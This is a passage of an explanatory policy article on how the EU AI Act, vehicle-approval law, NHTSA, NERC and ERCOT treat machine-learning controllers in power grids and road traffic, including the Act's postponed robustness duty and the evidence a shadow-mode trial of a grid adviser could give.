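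The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies may well dispute whether retraining a policy counts as a significant change.

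The duty applies to a learned grid controller only if the controller is a safety component. The amended Act defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The Act excludes systems used solely for convenience or to optimise performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's draft guidelines show how hard it is to decide which systems are high-risk. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the Commission's site, lists a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk but not one that forecasts electricity demand. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability, but not if it finds anomalies for an operator to check, because it then only "enriches" the operator's decision. A program that advises dispatchers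 on which lines to switch could plausibly belong in either group. A controller that switches lines by itself is almost certainly high-risk if a mistake could black out a hospital.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that the operator must be one its government has designated a "critical entity". The same program could therefore be high-risk at one electricity company and unregulated at another. A large transmission operator would probably qualify, but a small local network might not.

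### Why cars fall under separate rules

The EU AI Act mentions road traffic but leaves cars mostly to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to vehicles covered by those laws, and Article 15, which contains the robustness duty, is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The duty can therefore apply to self-driving cars only through those future rules, which will determine its exact content.

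The July amendment also allows member states to let companies test AI in such products under real conditions. Companies agree a plan with the authorities and check whether the AI meets the Act's requirements, including those on robustness. These tests could produce useful evidence about European roads if the plans include difficult conditions and outside researchers can see the results.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a driving policy before its release. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it can investigate defects and seek recalls. This system produces good data after deployment, including the reports behind Waymo's crash comparison, but does much less to make a company prove beforehand that its cars can recognise a closed lane. Most of that responsibility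 falls on the company and on state regulators such as California's.

### North American grid operators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding reliability standards for the continent's main power grids and has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper discusses the grid's growing complexity and the large number of new AI products on the market. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the US Department of Energy after a 2023 executive order on AI, focuses on how AI could help keep the grid reliable.

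White papers and comments are not binding standards. But an operator has to meet NERC's existing standards whichever software it uses, so it can't excuse an overloaded line by saying that a neural network recommended the switching action. This obligation gives operators a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't specify what evidence they should ask a supplier for.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes a limited role for machine learning. It gives control room staff forecasts, insights and recommendations so that they can make faster, better-informed decisions. European researchers plan a similar advisory role for their grid agents.

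An operator could gather evidence for such an adviser by running it alongside the control room for a year without following its recommendations. This would be safe and use real data, including the measurement errors that simulators tend to leave out. But whenever the dispatchers chose a different action, only a simulator could estimate the effect of the recommended one. A quiet year would also contain few of the emergencies in which the advice matters most.
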